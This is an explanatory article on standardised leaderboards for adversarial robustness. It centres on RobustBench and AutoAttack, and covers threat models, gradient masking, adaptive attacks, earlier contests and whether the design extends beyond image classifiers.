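# Standardised leaderboards for adversarial robustness, and whether the RobustBench design works beyond images

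## Adversarial examples and why robustness claims needed a common test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes the same risk for spam and malware filters, ad blockers and digital assistants, where someone may gain from the mistake.

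Researchers have proposed many defences against such inputs, but others soon broke most of them. For years researchers chose their own attacks for each paper, so published robustness figures were rarely comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers under one fixed set of attacks. Whether that design also works for loan records, computer programs, graphs or language models depends first on what robustness means and how it is measured.

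### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim that a classifier is robust can't be tested until its author specifies the attacker. This specification is called the threat model, and Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Goals differ by field. Any wrong label may count as a success against a photo classifier, whereas a malware author only wants a malicious program to pass as harmless. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they publish an algorithm and keep only the key secret.

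The attacker's capabilities are defined by the perturbation set, written Δ, which contains every change that the threat model allows. For images, researchers usually cap the change to any single pixel value, a limit they call an ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The budget has to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged, since otherwise the classifier's new answer might be correct.

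Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly for every permitted change. For a classifier f and n test inputs x₁ … xₙ with true labels y₁ … yₙ:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model's answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum over δ, the model scores 0 on an input if even one change in Δ makes its answer wrong.

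### Why every measurement is a bound

The minimum is hard to find because there are too many altered images to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At a budget of 8/255, each value can take 17 whole-number settings if it is at least 8 from both ends of the 0–255 scale. One photograph can therefore have up to 17^3072 versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

Exact methods avoid enumeration by reasoning about the network's structure, but the number of cases they may have to check also grows exponentially. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through and turn a negative one into zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but 300 units can have up to 2^300 combinations of states. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that puts off splitting the problem into these cases as long as it can, and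 used it to prove properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLU units each. The paper also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

Despite nine years of progress, neural network verification is still an open problem, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One of the competition's tasks uses vision transformers, a common type of image model. Its proposers cut the models down to two or three layers, set the perturbation budget at 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and gave the tools 100 seconds per image. The competition does include an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it involve changing only one pixel.

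In practice, then, researchers approach robust accuracy from two sides. An attack is a search through Δ for a change that fools the model. If it finds one, the model has certainly failed on that input. If it finds none, a better search might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change alters the answer on a given input. Some inputs without a proof may be safe all the same, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

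certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The two bounds are often far apart. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust model in *VanillaBench* (2026) classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that networks trained on adversarial examples often hold up well under attack but are generally difficult to verify, while training that makes a network easy to verify tends to lower its ordinary accuracy. Croce and colleagues chose to rank models by the upper bound, reasoning that it is usually much closer to the true robust accuracy, especially for models not trained for certification.

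A weak attack fools the model on fewer inputs and so produces a higher robust accuracy score, and the score alone doesn't show whether the model was strong or the attack poor. Such a score is also harder to refute than a certificate. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that one counterexample inside the certified region contradicts a certificate, while a claim of 60% robust accuracy already allows for failures. To refute that claim, a critic needs an attack that succeeds on more of the test set.

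### How a defence can defeat an attack without being robust

A white-box attack uses the model's internals. The most common one, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the perturbation set and computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error. It takes a small step that increases the error, moves the image back into the perturbation set if the step left it, and repeats. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. An attacker might submit thousands of slightly different images and compare the outputs, or build adversarial examples on their own model and hope that they also fool the target.

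Gradient-based attacks need a useful gradient, and a defence can remove it without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. The k-Winners-Take-All defence, for example, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive, so the model's error changes in jumps that the gradient does not capture. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a version also trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, instead followed the average slope around each image, estimated from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

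Gradient masking often produces detectable signs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined a defence that recodes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. The model kept 80% accuracy under the designers' white-box attack, but a black-box attack using adversarial examples made on another model reduced it to 67%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the weaker white-box result means that attack was failing for technical reasons. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% by using a smooth approximation in place of the recoding step. This was well below the roughly 50% that the same kind of training achieves without the defence. Seven of the nine defences they studied, all from one 2018 conference, relied on masked gradients.

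Both of these successful attacks were adaptive, meaning that they were designed for one particular defence, based on how it worked. The adjustment need not involve gradients. Another defence in the study by Tramèr and colleagues adds random noise to each input and rejects the input if the model's class scores shift too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. The detector picks up the abnormally high confidence in a wrong answer that standard attacks produce. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, and the detector caught at most 17%. Once they also accounted for the noise, it caught none.

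Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all of the original papers had included some adaptive attack, and concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles attacks from reusable components and tunes them to each defence. Across 24 defences, the tool matched or beat AutoAttack, the fixed ensemble of four attacks that RobustBench runs, and for 10 of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. Automation can therefore do more than Tramèr and colleagues allowed, so a leaderboard with a fixed attack is not hopeless, but a fixed attack can still miss many adversarial examples. The cycle of proposing and breaking defences also continues, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which finds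 that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### Averages and worst cases

Running several attacks can catch failures that any one of them would miss, but the results then have to be combined into a single score. For example, two attacks might each fool a model on three inputs out of ten, with no inputs in common.

| Inputs | Under attack A | Under attack B | Correct under both |
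|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | wrong | correct | no |
| 4–6 | correct | wrong | no |
| 7–10 | correct | correct | yes |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Accuracy is 70% under each of the two attacks, so taking the worse result instead of the average makes no difference. Counting an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks gives 40%.

Only the 40% estimates robust accuracy, because an input counts as robust only if the model is right for every permitted change, and the table already contains a harmful change for six of the ten inputs. An average would describe an attacker who picks a method at random and keeps to it even after it fails. It is also easy to inflate, since adding eight attacks that fool nothing would raise it to 94% while leaving the per-input figure at 40%. Further attacks can only lower the per-input figure or leave it unchanged. Even 40% is an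 upper bound, because a third attack might fool the model on input 7.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, named the per-input method attack bundling and showed how much accuracy under the strongest single attack can overstate robustness. With 100 inputs and 100 attacks that each succeed on a different input, the strongest single attack leaves accuracy at 99%, while the bundled attack reduces it to zero. The method assumes that an attacker can try several attacks before committing to one. A white-box attacker can do this on a private copy of the model, but an attacker short of time or at risk of detection may be unable to.

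Robust accuracy is an average over inputs, so it does not show how vulnerable the weakest ones are. Jung and Szyller planted deliberately mislabelled images in the training data of a defended model, then tried to push the model's answer back to the original label. They succeeded for 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned, compared with 36.82% for a conventional attack on ordinary images at the same budget. Planted images are unusual by construction, so the result does not discredit robust accuracy, but a user who cares about the most exposed cases needs more than that average.

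### Earlier attempts at a common test

Google Brain organised the first large contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2017. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that teams submitted programs and the organisers ran the attacks against 107 defences on 5,000 secret images. Separating attackers from defenders removed a conflict of interest, but the ranking used average accuracy over all attacks. The winner averaged 95.3% but scored 11.8% against the most effective attack on it. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. These worst-case figures each come from a single attack. A score that counted an image as correct only if the defence classified it correctly under every attack would have been the same or lower.

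The attackers also could not query the defences. One of the organisers' baselines was an exception. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the baseline's developers released the model after the first round, which let entrants mount white-box attacks on it. That baseline averaged 77.3% but fell to 1.9% against its worst attack.

The 2018 contest corrected much of this. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, let attackers query each model up to 1,000 times per image and see only the predicted label. For each image, the organisers took the smallest successful change found by any of the five best attacks, and a model's score was the median size of those changes. The score was therefore based on the worst case for each image and measured distance instead of accuracy. The winning entry, out of about 2,000 submissions, used the training method described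 in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). But an attacker limited to labels and 1,000 queries is much weaker than one with full access to the model. Both contests also had fixed deadlines, so an attack invented a month later could not change the ranking. Croce and colleagues object that such a contest captures only the best defences of its moment.

DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform by Ling and colleagues, compared many attacks with many defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) found that it averaged results over both attacks and threat models, so a reported robustness of 60% assumed an attacker who first picks a type of permitted change at random. DEEPSEC's developers had also generated adversarial examples on undefended models and reused them against the defences, which tests only whether the examples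 transfer between models. Some limits on changes to the image were so loose that an attacker could turn any image solid grey. The code also had faults. One simple attack succeeded 30.4% of the time in DEEPSEC and 66% of the time in Carlini's implementation, on the same model. A common test that uses a weak attack overstates the robustness of every entry and makes the results look authoritative.

The RobustML website collected robustness claims alongside outside attempts to refute them. It ran no attacks of its own and relied on volunteers to break each entry, so a defence that nobody had attacked kept its original claim. The format suited adaptive attacks well, but Croce and colleagues note that evaluations arrived too rarely for the site to give a current picture of the field.

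RobustBench sits between these two. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on every entry in the ranking for adversarial changes, score each input by its worst case, and record stronger attack results that outsiders send in at any time. They also restrict which kinds of model may enter, because a fixed attack is only informative about models it can attack properly.

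## What RobustBench requires of a submitted model

RobustBench is a group of leaderboards, each with its own dataset and type of permitted change, so a submitter must first choose one. For all the adversarial leaderboards, Croce and colleagues assume a white-box attacker and take their budgets from earlier research.

### Datasets and budgets

CIFAR-10 is the most popular of the three image datasets. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

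Croce and colleagues also set an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the CIFAR collections, although only CIFAR-10 has entries for it. An ℓ2 budget limits the total change to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and δᵢ is the change to the i-th of d values, the rule is:

$$\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}\;\le\;0.5$$

The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. If the attacker changes every value equally, the ℓ2 budget allows a change of only 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009 per value, or about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale, while the ℓ∞ budget allows 8. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so a model's score on one leaderboard doesn't determine its score on the other.

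Separate leaderboards cover common corruptions such as fog and blur. These are not chosen to fool a particular model, so the score is the average accuracy across all types and severities.

### Three restrictions on the model

A model can enter the adversarial leaderboards only if its gradients are generally non-zero, its answers involve no randomness and it runs no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

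The rule on gradients excludes, for example, models that round their inputs, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Attacks that use only the model's outputs can still run, but they tend to be weaker. A smooth approximation of the kind Athalye and colleagues used can also work, but the right one depends on the defence and is hard to build into a standard test. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients, so they expected to lose little by excluding such models.

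A model must also give the same answer every time it receives the same image. Random noise inside a model makes its gradients noisy. Attackers usually average the gradient over many runs to compensate, but this isn't always enough.

Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous. Suppose a model labels an altered image correctly in 90% of runs. An attacker with one try has a 10% chance of success, but one with ten independent tries has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. A leaderboard would have to set the number of tries before it could score the model.

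The ban on optimisation loops excludes defences that solve a small search problem for every image, for instance by finding a clean image that resembles the input and classifying that instead. To compute a gradient, an attacker has to work backwards through every step of the search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Evaluators usually turn instead to attacks with hand-crafted objectives, which again differ from one defence to the next.

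The restrictions also exclude some defences that work, so a defence's absence from the ranking is not evidence against it. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that defences with such guarantees can be robust even when they break the rules. But they put reliable scores ahead of openness, because no standard attack is known to work well across the excluded defences, and an open leaderboard would have ranked some of them far too high. The restrictions may bias the leaderboard towards the kinds of model that are easy to attack, and Croce and colleagues promised to lift each one once a reliable standard test exists for the models it excludes.

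Models with certificates may enter if they meet the three conditions. RobustBench lists one small network with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, so the AutoAttack score is at most 0.4 points too high. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### From submission to ranked score

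Developers submit a model by filling in a template in the project's public code repository. They need a public paper describing the method, which can be a preprint. They must also give the maintainers the checkpoint (the file of trained weights), but they don't have to publish it. If a model's developers have run AutoAttack themselves, Croce and colleagues will temporarily list the model without a checkpoint. They mark the result as "unverified" and may remove it if the checkpoint doesn't arrive.

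The maintainers rerun AutoAttack on each checkpoint, so developers can't inflate the standard score through their own choice of attack. Publication at a selective conference is a poor substitute for this check. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists a defence from ICCV 2019 with a robust accuracy of 0.28% and one from ICLR 2020 with 0.26%.

Each entry lists the AutoAttack result and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any recorded attack has produced. RobustBench ranks models by the second figure. The two are usually identical or a few hundredths of a point apart, but they differ more for some models that add a component to an existing robust network. Examples are MeanSparse, which takes internal values that are close to their average and replaces them with that average, and a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

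| Component added | Dataset | Original model, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component seemed to improve on the original model by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but a further attack brought the score below that of the original model. For MeanSparse, this attack used a smooth approximation of the added component, and for the neural ODE block it reused adversarial examples made on the original network. The lower scores remove the evidence of a gain, but they don't prove that the components do harm, since every score is an upper bound and the original models may not have been tested with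 an equally tailored attack. They also show that AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies the restrictions.

The maintainers add checkpoints, with the developers' permission, to the Model Zoo, a code library that had more than 80 models in 2021. A user can load a model in two lines of code without reconciling differences in architecture and input scaling. The collection also helps people who design attacks, who had mostly tested new ones on the same two public models. On one of those models, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. Testing on many models makes it harder to mistake an attack that happens to suit one model for an attack that is better in general.

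### The leaders in 2021 and 2026

In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at 8/255. As of December 2026, that model ranks eleventh on RobustBench, and a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first with 73.71%. The MeanSparse version of the same network is second, but it is first in *VanillaBench*, which ranks models by the AutoAttack column.

The top ImageNet model in Croce and colleagues' Model Zoo table is MIMIR Swin-L, a vision transformer with 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255. The next model has 59.56%. On a test of 5,000 images, the number used in the maintainers' sample command for ImageNet, that difference is six images.

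The leader may not be the most robust model published. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a model with one billion parameters, trained on one billion images. That is more than 11 points above MIMIR Swin-L, but the model isn't in the Model Zoo table. New entries also seem to have stopped, since *VanillaBench* found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence of how robust its listed models are than of the best robustness achieved so far.

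### What the ranking does not control for

Croce and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models. But the rules standardise only the test, so developers can choose the network, the length of training and the training images, and each choice can change the score by several points.

Network size alone has a large effect. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) has three CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, each trained with 100 million images produced by a generative model. The smallest network has a robust accuracy of 58.50%, a larger one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%.

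Synthetic images matter even more. Each of the ten models now ahead of the 2021 leader used between 20 million and 300 million of them, either directly or through a network it builds on. The present leader used 300 million, or 6,000 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. One training method, the Decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss, reaches 67.73% with 20 million synthetic images and 57.09% without any, even though the network trained without them is deeper. The leaderboard's column for extra data doesn't count synthetic images, which are mentioned only in a note under the paper's title.

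Pan and Yao (2026) removed these differences in *FastAT Benchmark*. They trained more than twenty methods on the same small network for 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, with no added images, and repeated each run three times. Most were fast methods, which build each adversarial training example in one step instead of many.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
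|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT (single-step) | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| LIET (single-step) | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| Multi-step, without weight averaging | 44.33% | 6,954 s |

The top three methods are within half a point of one another, although the winner took more than twice as long to train as either of the others. LIET comes from Pan and Yao's own group, but they ran every method in the same code. Weight averaging, which smooths the network's weights during training, adds about 6 points to the multi-step method. The leading CIFAR-10 score has risen by only slightly more than that since 2021 (7.15 points). A reader who saw only the scores could easily credit a new training method with a gain that came from a setting like weight averaging.

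Scores can also vary widely between training runs of the same method. ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack across three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which suggests that training sometimes collapsed. RobustBench scores a single checkpoint, and its rules don't stop developers from submitting the best of several runs.

Pan and Yao also warn that a very large synthetic training set may blur the boundary between training and test images and so inflate robustness scores. Their benchmark avoids the problem by banning such data, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

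A higher rank is therefore weak evidence for a better training method, unless the two entries used similar networks and data. The ranking is still useful to someone who only wants the most robust available model.

### What a high rank leaves open

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy), but a reader also needs the accuracy of an undefended model for comparison. *VanillaBench* supplies this for 186 RobustBench models. The last two columns show how many percentage points the robust models lose on average.

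| Leaderboard | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against the best undefended model | Loss against the same or a similar network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, because the best undefended models also benefit from newer designs and more data. It is only approximate, since about half of the comparisons use a related network instead of the same one.

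The loss of clean accuracy is much smaller for some of the best CIFAR-10 models. The bottom row of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a normally trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, although *VanillaBench* states that RobustBench provides no undefended baselines. The present leader has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, which is 1.1 points below that network and 5.8 points below the best undefended model, at 99.50%. The loss remains large on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench's leading model classifies only 75.22% of unaltered images correctly.

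A rank also covers only one type of change to the input. In Croce and colleagues' example of heavy fog, a normally trained CIFAR-10 model is 74.4% accurate, while three models trained for ℓ∞ robustness score between 22.0% and 38.8%, so someone who expects fog would choose badly by following the ℓ∞ ranking. Fog is an unfavourable case, though. Averaged over all the common corruptions, the 2021 leader reaches 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for the normally trained model.

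Real attackers can also choose between types of change, and a model's accuracy may be much lower when they can use either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ2 change on each image. Croce and colleagues named combined budgets as a possible extension in 2021, and a separate leaderboard, MultiRobustBench, addressed the problem in 2023. The main RobustBench leaderboards still rank models separately for each budget.

Robust accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model sorts images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet models confidently gave different labels. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of four robust models matched people's choices on its own disputed pictures between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance.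 The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

The design of the test explains part of this result. When two models pick different labels and a person must choose one of them, exactly one model agrees with the person, so the average over both models has to be 50%. The test could still have favoured one of the four models, but none did clearly better than the rest. In a second comparison without this limitation, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other RobustBench models on the same pictures, none of which had been used to create them. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures are unusual by design, so the gap on ordinary photographs may be smaller, but robustness to small pixel changes clearly hasn't made these models categorise images as people do.

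### The proposal to go beyond images

Croce and colleagues cautioned in 2021 that a good RobustBench score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, since small pixel changes and common corruptions may not represent all realistic attacks. They suggested that the benchmark's structure and principles should also suit other domains, such as natural language processing and malware detection. This would take more domain-specific expertise, they said, and they invited other research communities to contribute.

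Some of the rules carry over easily beyond images, since a maintainer can require a paper and a checkpoint, rerun the test and record stronger attacks for any kind of model. The budgets and the restrictions are harder to transfer. A pixel change of 8/255 has no obvious equivalent in a sentence or a computer program, and a program may stop working after a small edit. The rule on gradients would exclude ensembles of decision trees, which are common in malware detection and on tabular data, because their output changes only in jumps.

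## The fixed attack, and when it is not enough

AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard test, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Before AutoAttack, anyone evaluating a defence had to choose a step size, a loss function and a number of restarts, and a poor choice made the model look more robust than it was. Croce and Hein (2020) removed these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They also combined attacks that work in different ways, because most defence papers relied on projected gradient descent or weaker versions of it.

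### An automatic step size

In ordinary projected gradient descent, the attacker fixes the step size in advance. Croce and Hein found that the attack then stops improving after a few iterations. Extremely small steps avoid this plateau but don't give better results, so a longer run can't make up for a badly chosen step size.

Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. For an ℓ∞ budget, iteration k computes:

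$$z=P\big(x_k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\big)$$

$$x_{k+1}=P\big(x_k+0.75\,(z-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\big)$$

L is the loss that the attack is designed to increase, η is the step size, and P moves the image back into the perturbation set. The term with 0.25 carries over part of the previous movement, which steadies the search. The step size starts at twice the budget, which is the full width of the range allowed for each pixel value.

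In a run of 100 iterations, the program checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last check increased the loss. It also does so if the highest loss so far hasn't risen since the last check, unless it halved the step size at that check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

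Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary projected gradient descent on 43 models. With the most common loss function, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models with masked gradients, where an extreme fixed step size happened to work best.

### Why the loss function matters

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Most attacks try to increase the cross-entropy loss, −log of the probability assigned to the true class. This loss depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change the model's predictions, but it pushes the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the gradient almost vanishes.

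Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. For true class y and logits z, with z₍₁₎ the largest logit and z₍₃₎ the third largest, it is:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the loss is positive when the model's answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because the numerator and denominator grow or shrink by the same factor.

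| Logits | Cross-entropy loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0.000000002 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −0.5 |

An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can use even a tiny gradient. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds a value as small as 10⁻⁸⁷ to zero, which gives the attack no direction. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, where nearly every gradient entry was zero. The model's accuracy under Auto-PGD was 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% with the DLR loss.

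AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. It runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On the CIFAR and ImageNet models that Croce and Hein compared, the targeted form beat the untargeted form in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 points.

The attack's DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs four. A leaderboard for malware detectors, which only sort programs into harmful and harmless, would therefore need a different loss.

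### The other two attacks and the order of the runs

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and one wrong class as flat and moves the image towards it. It also uses gradients, but of the logits themselves, and it sometimes works on models whose gradients make other attacks fail.

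Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients can't stop it. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to a mistake.

| Order | Attack | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
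| 4 | Square Attack | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

Croce and colleagues explain that each attack runs only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. This saves computation without changing the score, because an image counts as a failure once one attack succeeds.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For the other model, its figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation. Thirteen models fell by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. The largest drop was on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where one defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

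Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at exactly 8/255, sixteen had scores that changed by less than 6 points, so their original tests were somewhat too weak but broadly right. The other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points, and could not have been identified from their published scores.

Results for five CIFAR-10 models show why the test needs several attacks. The table lists each model by its defence's lead developers and gives its accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031.

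| Model | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

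On the Carmon model, the DLR attack alone would have been enough. On the Pang model, an evaluator who used only the cross-entropy loss would have reported 89.48% robust accuracy for a defence with no robustness. FAB failed completely on the Xiao model, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. The attacks fool the Wang and Zhang model on different images, so together they lower its accuracy by 2.2 points more than the best single attack does.

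The DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while the cross-entropy version was as much as 89 points behind. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

### The warning flag

The Xiao model satisfies all of RobustBench's entry restrictions, yet AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of that reduction, although it doesn't use the model's gradients and the other three attacks do. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign of masked gradients and ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, which lowered accuracy to 7.4%.

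The model uses the k-Winners-Take-All defence, which Tramèr and colleagues broke almost completely with a tailored attack, so even 7.4% may be too high.

Croce and colleagues then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. The leaderboard marks such entries as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers run additional attacks on them and invite others to do the same. In 2021 the Xiao model was the only entry with this mark.

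The flag takes little extra computation because it compares results that AutoAttack already produces, but it detects only one kind of failure. If a defence defeats both Square Attack and the gradient-based attacks, no gap appears between their results, so the flag is not triggered.

The threshold may not suit other data either. Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's main results, including several that kept more than 90% accuracy. Designers of a leaderboard for other data would have to find out how large a gap is normal there before treating one as a warning.

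### Newer attack ensembles

RobustBench's maintainers promised to replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently beat it on many models with similar compute. Several groups have tried to build one. *AUTO-ART*, a survey by Talluri (2026), reports that the Margin Decomposition attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models, but does not say by how much. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a search procedure to choose the attacks and their settings, whereas Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's by hand.

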